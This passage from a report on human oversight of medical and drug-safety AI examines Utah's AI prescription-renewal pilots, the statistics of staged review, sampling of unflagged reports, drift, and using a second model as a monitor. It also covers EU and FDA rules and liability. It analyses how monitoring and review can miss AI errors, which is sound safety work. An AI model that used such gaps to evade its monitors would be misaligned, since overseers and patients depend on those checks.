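The renewal contract includes several of the controls described above. Doctronic's system compares a photograph of the pill bottle or label with the patient's verified identity, then searches a prescription database for a more recent prescription. If the dose has changed, the case goes to a physician. The system logs every decision point, and pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI. Either the state or the company can end the agreement at any time.

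If the system can't identify the patient or read the prescription, it gives the patient an email address for technical support, which looks like a weak fallback. It may be fine for someone with a month of tablets left, but a patient about to run out of a blood thinner needs a clinician or pharmacist that day.

The only official results so far concern the first stage. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had analysed cases in which its system and the physicians disagreed, and rated the risk from none to "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

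In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the renewal pilot because they feared that the AI would authorise renewals without the necessary clinical oversight. The state refused because a physician still approved every renewal, as the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains. Physician approval is a good reason to continue the first stage, but it does not answer the board's concern about what happens when physicians stop approving renewals in advance. The state promised that Doctronic would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the next stage, and invited the board to examine the data.

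Nolla's pilot is too recent to have results. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in earlier cases. If those clinicians saw the recommendations before making their own judgments, some of the agreement may reflect automation bias. The figure also doesn't distinguish harmless differences of opinion from dangerous mistakes. The state's safety ratings for Doctronic's disagreements are more useful because they make this distinction.

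### What an error-free stage can show

Suppose physicians review n decisions and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For all but very small n, the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

The last column of the table shows the chance of seeing a harm that affects one patient in 10,000.

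| Patients reviewed | Upper limit with no errors | Upper limit with one error | Chance of seeing the rare harm at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% | 1% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 5% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.4% | 12% |

After 100 acne patients without an error, an error rate of nearly 3% is still plausible. That might be acceptable for mild skin creams, but probably not for blood thinners. After 500 patients without an error, the upper limit on the plausible rate falls to 0.6%, but there is still a 95% chance of having missed a harm that affects one in 10,000 patients. If 100,000 people then used the service, about 10 would suffer that harm. Showing with 95% confidence that its rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients without a case.

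These limits assume that physicians notice every error. If they catch only 62% of errors, as in the earlier reviewer test example, the upper limit after 100 apparently error-free cases is 4.8%. The limits also assume that later patients resemble the first ones. People who volunteer for an AI service in its first weeks may be younger or healthier than those who come later.

An average can also hide a dangerous subgroup. Doctronic's list has 192 entries, so 250 patients with one renewal each would average 1.3 cases per entry. Common medicines would have many more, and others would have none. The list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. The state could move each class of drug to the next stage separately. Under Dinsmore's version of the rule, that would require 2,250 reviewed renewals, 250 for each of the nine classes on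 the list.

Some harms take longer to appear than the pilot lasts. Hydroxychloroquine, which can damage the retina after years of use, is also on Doctronic's list. A physician can judge whether a renewal looks appropriate today, but a 12-month pilot can't show how many patients will lose vision because renewals became easier and they skipped eye examinations. Requiring a recent eye examination before each renewal would protect these patients much better than a larger sample.

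Rare harms are more likely to be found through side-effect reports from many patients. Those reports can reveal a problem with AI prescribing only if they record that an AI system issued the prescription.

### Sampling the reports that nobody reads

Sampling can measure a more common error, such as serious cases that the seriousness classifier misses. In the earlier example of 100,000 reports, the classifier left 81,500 unflagged, and 500 of those were serious. Specialists who read a random 5% of the unflagged reports, or 4,075, can expect to find about 25 serious ones. At six minutes per report, this takes just over 400 hours.

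The department can correct the 25 reports it finds, but the other 475 stay in the database as non-serious. To correct those, it would have to read all the remaining reports or find a better way to search for the misclassified ones.

The estimate is also fairly rough, because chance alone could easily produce anywhere from 16 to 35 serious reports in the sample. Multiplying by 20 gives 320 to 700 missed cases, which puts the model's sensitivity between 93% and 97%. If specialists overlook 30% of the serious reports they read, they will find only 17 or 18 and underestimate the number of missed cases.

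This calculation works only if the sample is random. Reading the reports most likely to be wrong is a better way to find missed cases, but multiplying the number found that way by 20 would greatly overestimate the total. A department with enough time to do both should keep the two samples separate.

### Criteria for reducing and restoring review

CIOMS recommends that organisations choose performance indicators and acceptance criteria before launch, taking into account how well people do the same task. At first, people should review a large share of cases. If the indicators stay within the agreed limits and experts are satisfied with sampled output, the organisation can gradually check fewer cases, or check them less often or less thoroughly.

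If performance falls, CIOMS says the organisation using the system can increase human review or require full review, either indefinitely or until the results meet the criteria again. It can also retrain the model on recent or difficult examples. If these remedies don't work or cost too much, it should retire the system. CIOMS says the criteria for both reducing and tightening review should be written down.

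Utah's renewal contract fixes the number of patients in each stage and lists measures such as agreement between physicians and the AI, but sets no passing thresholds. CIOMS calls for criteria but suggests no numbers. A usable plan needs criteria with numerical thresholds. If the state wanted 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of renewals contained a potentially harmful error, it would need about 300 renewals without such an error, 475 with one or 630 with two. A first stage of 250 would be too short even if it had no such errors. Repeated checks also give a company several chances to pass by luck, so the state should fix the checkpoints in advance and make each one slightly stricter than a single check would need to be.

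The rule for restoring review needs similar care. Under the context-of-use statement for the unreviewed classifier, full review resumes when the weekly check of 50 reports finds two or more missed cases. The table applies this rule and two others to the 100,000-report example. It assumes that specialists recognise every serious report they read and that the model's sensitivity drops from 95% to 90%, which doubles the missed cases.

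| Rule for restoring full review | Reports read per year | False alarms per year before the drop | Average time to notice the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more missed cases among 50 in a week | 2,600 | 2 | 8 weeks |
| Two or more among 78 in a week | About 4,060 | 4 | 4 weeks |
| Five or more among 340 in a month | 4,080 | Fewer than 1 | 11 weeks |

The second and third rules require about the same reading time, but the monthly one has fewer false alarms and takes much longer to detect the drop. A company should choose between them by comparing the burden of an unnecessary return to full review with the harm from more missed cases. In eight weeks, the drop would cause the model to miss about 77 additional serious reports.

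Another weakness of the context-of-use statement is that, after a failed check, specialists reread only the reports labelled since the last satisfactory check, which may be a single week's. Performance could have dropped two months earlier, and earlier checks could have missed it by chance. Specialists should reread reports back to the likely cause, such as a software update, or to the start of the year if they can't find a cause.

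Full review is possible only if the company still has enough reviewers. At 100,000 reports a year, reading every report takes about 190 hours a week. If the company has kept only two specialists who can each read for 35 hours a week, the backlog will grow by more than 1,200 reports a week. CIOMS advises including AI systems in the business continuity plan, which sets out how essential work continues during a failure. The plan could include trained staff in other departments, a contract with an outside firm and a set order for reading the backlog. Reports about new medicines and possible deaths should come first.

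### Data drift and model updates

Data drift is a change in the cases a model receives, or in how their features relate to the right answer. Some changes are easy to notice without knowing the right answers. The classifier in the example flags 18.5% of reports, or about 356 a week. A drop to 15% in one week would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The cause might be a new reporting form or a batch of reports in another language.

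A fall in sensitivity can be hard to see in the share of reports flagged. If sensitivity dropped from 95% to 90%, the classifier would flag 18% of reports instead of 18.5%, or about 10 fewer a week. The department therefore needs to monitor the incoming reports and read a random sample of the unflagged ones.

Hospitals have seen both false alerts and missed cases. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alert because the model was producing spurious alerts. The pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the hospital's clinical AI committee decided to stop using the model. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues described the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. Missed cases are much harder for staff to notice than extra alerts, because no alert appears. Researchers had to compare scores from the first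 version of Epic's model with patients' records to find out how many cases it had missed.

A check at launch can catch a mismatch before it affects many patients, as it did with Kelly and colleagues' mammography system. Hospitals can repeat the check after replacing a scanner or changing their record software.

Updates can also make earlier test results out of date. Doctronic's contract provides for regular changes to the AI's safety settings and for "feedback loops" that use clinical outcomes to train it. But the contract sets the stages by number of patients and has no rule for restarting the count after an update. If the model changed after the 240th patient, the next stage would begin after physicians had approved only 10 of the new version's decisions in advance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026)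 requires written approval from all parties for any change to Nolla's agreed proposal. The state should specify which model updates count as such a change.

A safer way to update is to run the new version silently beside the old one. The seriousness classifier handles about 8,300 reports a month. If the versions disagree on 3%, specialists would need 25 hours to read the roughly 250 reports in question. These disagreements show which version makes fewer errors, but not how many reports both get wrong, so the department also needs to check a random sample of reports on which the versions agree. It should keep the old version ready in case the new one fails.

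How much review the system needs after a change should depend on what changed. A corrected spelling in a list of medicines may need only a short test, while a new language model should go back to the first stage, where a person approves every output. The company can't follow this plan if a supplier can replace the model without notice, so the contract should require a fixed version and advance warning of any replacement.

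### Using one model to check another

CIOMS suggests that organisations consider using AI to help people monitor other AI systems. Under Doctronic's contract, for example, a language model reviews every patient interaction. A second model can read far more cases than people can, but it may make the same errors as the first.

Suppose a second model reads the 81,500 reports that the first model did not flag, and sends any it classifies as serious to a specialist. In general, it correctly flags 80% of serious reports and wrongly flags 2% of non-serious ones. If its errors are independent of the first model's, it will flag 80% of the 500 serious reports that the first model missed. If it tends to miss the same reports, it might flag only 30% of those 500.

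| Check on the unflagged reports | Reports people read | Missed cases found | Missed cases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% sample | 4,075 | 25 | 475 |
| Second model, independent errors | 2,020 | 400 | 100 |
| Second model, many shared errors | 1,770 | 150 | 350 |

Even with many shared errors, the second model finds six times as many missed cases as the random sample, with less than half the reading, so it is well worth using to find errors. But it can't replace the random sample, because a department that sees only the 150 cases the model found can't tell that another 350 remain.

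To measure the shared errors, specialists should read a random sample of the reports that both models passed. In 4,000 such reports, they would expect to find about 5 serious ones if the models' errors were independent, and about 18 if the models shared as many errors as in the last row. The department should do this check before it lets the second model replace any human review.

Two models are more likely to share errors if they come from the same supplier or were trained on the same data. Hiding the first model's answer and reasoning from the second can help prevent the second from repeating them. Ordinary software is usually a better check for rules that people can state exactly. For example, a fixed list of forbidden drugs doesn't depend on a second model's judgement. Utah reports that Doctronic's system has "hard stops" against dispensing controlled substances.

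A second model cannot correct an error if both models lack the necessary information. If a patient forgets to mention kidney disease when asking to renew a prescription, a model that reviews the conversation will probably find nothing wrong. A recent blood test or the patient's full medical record could reveal the problem, so the renewal system should check one of these before renewing any medicine that is dangerous for people with poor kidney function.

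## Meeting legal requirements and assigning responsibility

The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its medical device rules on some software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems and leaves the decision to a doctor. It does enforce them if the same software predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours. In the United States, a doctor's ability to check the advice can therefore help keep software out of device regulation. In the European Union, the maker of a high-risk system must provide that ability, and doing so doesn't exempt the maker from the rules.

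### What a human overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page puts the main duty on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The provider must supply it in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
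- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

Oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. For example, if software reports normal chest X-rays by itself, someone at the hospital would need to be able to withdraw a report, switch off the software and send all the X-rays to radiologists.

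Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each output of a medical system, though it usually requires at least two competent people to confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. Having a person monitor medical software without checking each case (human-on-the-loop) may therefore be enough if the risks allow it.

The Act also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider might try to make overseers aware of automation bias with a page in the manual, but even after 20 hours of training, physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse when given wrong advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce, and that the focus on providers does too little about the design and working conditions that cause the bias. For example, a provider can't stop a hospital from giving radiologists more images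 than they can properly read.

Under Article 26, the hospitals and companies that use a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains. They must also support their staff's understanding of AI, but a 2026 amendment makes clear that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

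### Which clinical systems are high-risk

A medical device that relies on AI is generally high-risk if it has to be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before they go on sale. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, which draws on the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), devices in classes IIa, IIb and III are high-risk, while most in class I, the lowest, are not. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually belongs in class IIa or above, so the X-ray, mammogram and eye-screening systems described earlier would almost certainly be high-risk.

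Devices that a hospital makes for its own use are not high-risk under this rule unless a notified body assesses them. If two hospitals ran nearly identical sepsis alerts, one bought and one made in-house, only the bought alert would be high-risk. A missed case would be equally dangerous for patients at either hospital, so the hospital that made its own alert should not treat the legal category as a risk rating.

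The Act has a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage. A system on the list can avoid the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm. Its provider must document that assessment before launch, and authorities can ask to see it.

AI inside a larger device can be high-risk if it is a "safety component". The 2026 amendment narrowed this term, so software meant only for convenience, efficiency or automation doesn't count as having a safety function. But a component still qualifies if its failure would endanger health. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, makes this point and advises providers to consider realistic failures as well as the stated purpose. For example, a program meant only to shorten brain scans might qualify if a fault could hide a small bleed.

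### Drug safety systems under the AI Act

Pharmacovigilance is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the product laws the Act refers to don't include the law on medicines. A seriousness classifier inside a drug company is therefore probably not high-risk. But if a hospital uses similar software to search a patient's record for signs of a drug reaction and advise the doctor to stop the medicine, the software could be a medical device and fall into the high-risk category, because it guides one patient's treatment.

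Companies therefore have to analyse drug safety systems case by case. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) should help, and the law firm Osborne Clarke expects their examples to show how regulators will treat AI at pharmaceutical companies. The guidelines emphasise a system's intended purpose, according to *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* from RAPS. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

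A company should record the intended purpose of each function separately and review it when the use changes. For instance, if the company starts sending its model's causality ratings to treating doctors, its original analysis no longer covers how the model is used. A system outside the high-risk category must still meet ordinary drug safety rules.

### The postponed deadlines

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 14, because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the separate list of uses and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The National Law Review warns organisations not to see the delay as a broad pause on AI regulation. EU medical device law, for example, already applies.

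Some systems will remain exempt after the deadline. A provider that has sold at least one unit of a model before then can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore buy a system in 2030 that lacks the oversight features in Article 14. Hospitals can protect themselves by requiring those features in the purchase contract. The rule also gives manufacturers a reason to put off major improvements.

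The AI Act's duties for medical devices may change again before they start. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it may limit the Act's requirements there. It has also proposed new medical device rules that would amend the Act's list of product laws (European Commission, 2025). The 2026 amendment moved machinery to a part of that list where most of the Act doesn't apply directly, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules. If medical devices were moved in the same way, hospitals would have to look to device law for the oversight requirements.

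### When US decision-support software escapes device regulation

In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on which software qualifies. The consultancy Innolitics has transcribed it in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Software has to meet all four criteria:

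1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

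Software that reads X-rays, mammograms or photographs of the retina fails the first criterion, no matter how carefully a clinician checks its output, and software that advises patients fails the third. The clinician's role therefore matters most for software that uses ordinary record data to advise professionals.

The law firm Hooper Lundy explains that such software previously had to offer a list of options. The FDA now also tolerates a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In the agency's examples, a small change in the task or data can bring the software back under FDA oversight.

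| FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | FDA oversees the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms and earlier treatment | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Suggests a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Suggests one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |
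| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Also analyses the image |

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining the method, the data and the test results in plain language. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected values. A doctor who sees that an antibiotic recommendation didn't take kidney function into account can order a blood test before prescribing.

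Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA adds that automation bias increases under time pressure. A sepsis alert meant to prompt immediate treatment would probably fail even if it displayed every value it used. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical. A warning that a patient may deteriorate within two days could be hard to classify.

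A more serious weakness is that the fourth criterion concerns whether clinicians *can* review the basis for the advice, and they may not do so in practice. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test usability. Experiments have found that showing people the reasons for an output doesn't reliably stop them from accepting wrong advice. Software could therefore meet all four criteria while its users approve nearly everything it recommends. Since the FDA won't have reviewed such software before sale, a hospital has even more reason to test how well its own clinicians catch the errors.

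### The FDA's ideas for more autonomous devices

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The agency's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page states that the paper is neither guidance nor a policy proposal and doesn't address whether the FDA would need new legal powers. The FDA accepted comments until 19 October.

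The paper rates a device's function by the consequences of a wrong output and by what the function does. The second scale has four levels:

- giving information without directing anyone to act
- directing someone to act
- acting under a clinician's supervision
- acting fully autonomously.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes some of the FDA's examples of how risk varies. Advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care is high-risk even though the software only gives information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection is less risky than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make advice less directive. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the risk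 may also be higher when the user is a patient, because patients are less able to recognise errors.

This grid resembles the FDA's risk matrix for AI in drug development, but it uses autonomy where the matrix uses the model's influence. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, interprets the autonomy scale as a measure of how probable harm is, since oversight decreases as autonomy rises. This interpretation holds only if the supervising clinician catches errors. A device whose supervisor approves everything would get a lower rating than a fully autonomous one, although patients would be no safer. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA suggests that tests may sometimes need to cover the clinician and the AI as a team, which could reveal this problem.

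The agency is considering an assessment modelled on the training and licensing of doctors. Developers would first test the finished device on standard cases, then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions. For example, they could run it silently alongside normal care, have it interview actors playing patients, or conduct a prospective study. Agents, which plan and carry out several steps by themselves, would face extra tests of whether they stay within safe limits, detect tool failures and stop for human approval before an irreversible action, such as giving a clot-dissolving drug that could cause a bleed.

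The most contested idea is to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The Innolitics author supports this, arguing that a study before launch covers only one model version and one patient group, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells help with both. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trade-offs for other devices but has been reluctant to make them.

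The trade-off seems reasonable for mild, reversible errors that clinicians can find by reviewing a sample of cases. It is much harder to defend in the stroke example, because monitoring would detect a dangerous fault only after it had harmed patients. Rare harms would also take a long time to show up.

Developers can't yet use the FDA's discussion paper to plan an application with confidence. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA paper doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require or which functions count as devices. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and key guidance followed only years later.

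### Duties in drug safety and manufacturing

A drug company remains responsible for reporting side effects whether an employee, a contractor or a model processes the reports. In the United States, it generally has 15 days to report a side effect that is serious and unexpected. If a classifier labels such a report non-serious and no employee reviews the label, the company can miss the deadline. A contract may let the company recover money from the software supplier, but it doesn't transfer the duty to report.

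Under the FDA's draft guidance on AI for drugs, safety departments keep records of how they assessed a model and make them available to inspectors, but don't routinely submit them. An inspector may therefore see the risk assessment for the first time after the model has missed reports. A company should date its records and keep the old versions, because an assessment written after the problem was discovered would be poor evidence of what the company knew when it reduced human review.

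Companies also want to know when regulators will accept less review. Bryant (2026), in *Has AI Forever Changed Governance Around PV Technology Use?*, suggests that a company might read the CIOMS guidance as allowing this after 12 months of dependable results. People would then check only the extractions that the model flags as low-confidence. Bryant works for ArisGlobal, which sells drug safety software, and acknowledges that nobody has formalised such a rule. Twelve months would be a poor criterion by itself, because what a department learns in that time depends on how many unflagged reports it checks.

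In January 2026 the European Medicines Agency and the FDA jointly issued ten principles for AI across the life of a medicine. They include a clear context of use, a risk-based approach and continued monitoring after launch. The principles aren't binding and set no numerical limits, so a company can't satisfy an inspector just by citing them, but they make it easier to use one set of documents for both agencies.

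The EU has proposed more specific rules for manufacturing in Annex 22, a planned addition to its guide to good manufacturing practice. The European Commission published the draft in July 2025 and consulted on it until October, but it does not appear to have become binding. For critical tasks, the draft would allow only models that don't change during use and always give the same output for the same input. Drug B's vial inspection could meet those conditions. Manufacturers could use large language models only for less critical tasks, with a qualified person responsible for the output.

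If a manufacturer tested a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, Annex 22 would also require it to keep records of that person's work. For a critical process, the person might have to check every output. The annex doesn't apply to drug safety departments, but this rule is sensible for them too.

### Who answers for an error

A regulator usually asks whether a company or hospital met its legal duties, whereas a court deciding on compensation asks whose negligence or defective product injured the patient. The court's answer depends on the country, and the developer, the organisation using the system and the reviewer may all share responsibility.

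The EU is making it easier to sue developers. Its new product liability directive explicitly treats software as a product and is due to cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Claims against clinicians and hospitals generally still depend on whether they acted with reasonable care.

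In assigning responsibility, the cause of an error matters more than who signed the decision. If a company wrongly files a serious side-effect report as non-serious, responsibility could fall as follows.

| Cause | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The supplier knew that the model did badly on translated reports and didn't tell customers | Developer |
| The company used the model on reports that its context-of-use statement excludes | Company |
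| Specialists had three minutes per report and couldn't open the attachments | Company |
| A specialist with enough time read about the hospital stay and still approved "non-serious" | Reviewer, though the model's label may have contributed |

Critics fear that organisations will blame the reviewer in all four cases. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A specialist who has to approve 140 reports a day can formally reject any of them, but has no time to find out which ones are wrong. After an error, the company can point to the specialist's signature, order more training and leave the workload unchanged. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

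One reply is that professionals have always been responsible for decisions based on tools they don't fully understand. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* (Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues, 2026) points out that clinicians have prescribed medicines such as aspirin without fully knowing how they work. The paper suggests judging an opaque AI tool partly by whether a clinician can justify relying on it, although it accepts that explanations may still matter for legal accountability. On this view, a reviewer is responsible for whether it was reasonable to trust the output, not for every error. This is fair only if the reviewer knows how well the model performs on similar cases and has time to look at the evidence.

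Defenders of the AI Act can also reply that it doesn't leave everything to the reviewer, since providers must make oversight possible and users must give overseers authority. That answers part of the criticism, but these duties don't start until December 2027 or August 2028, and overseers can make little use of their authority if they don't have enough time.

Another solution is to remove the nominal reviewer and hold the developer responsible. Under American Medical Association policy, developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for misdiagnoses that result directly from a system failure. This suits autonomous diabetic eye screening, but even there the clinic would still be responsible for blurred photographs or for failing to pass on a referral. The Digital Health Insights account of the FDA's discussion paper lists health systems' responsibility after deployment among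 the agency's open questions.

The best approach is to assign responsibility according to control, using reviewer test results as evidence. If reviewers accept more than a third of the model's errors in a test, as in the earlier example, and the company keeps the same procedure, disciplining one specialist for a typical miss would be unfair. Discipline would be much fairer if the specialist had skipped the reading that colleagues completed in the same time.

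### What an inspector could ask to see

- The context-of-use statement and risk rating, with dates and earlier versions
- The reasons for deciding that the system is or isn't a medical device or a high-risk system
- Test results for the model alone, the reviewers alone and both together, with missed cases and false alarms counted separately
- The full log of one case that the inspector chooses, including the model version, the threshold and any change a reviewer made
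- The number of cases each reviewer handled on the busiest days, and how often they overruled the model
- Results from random samples of the cases that nobody reviewed
- The names of the people who can stop the system, and a record of the last time someone did or practised it
- The supplier's notices of updates, and the tests the organisation ran before accepting them
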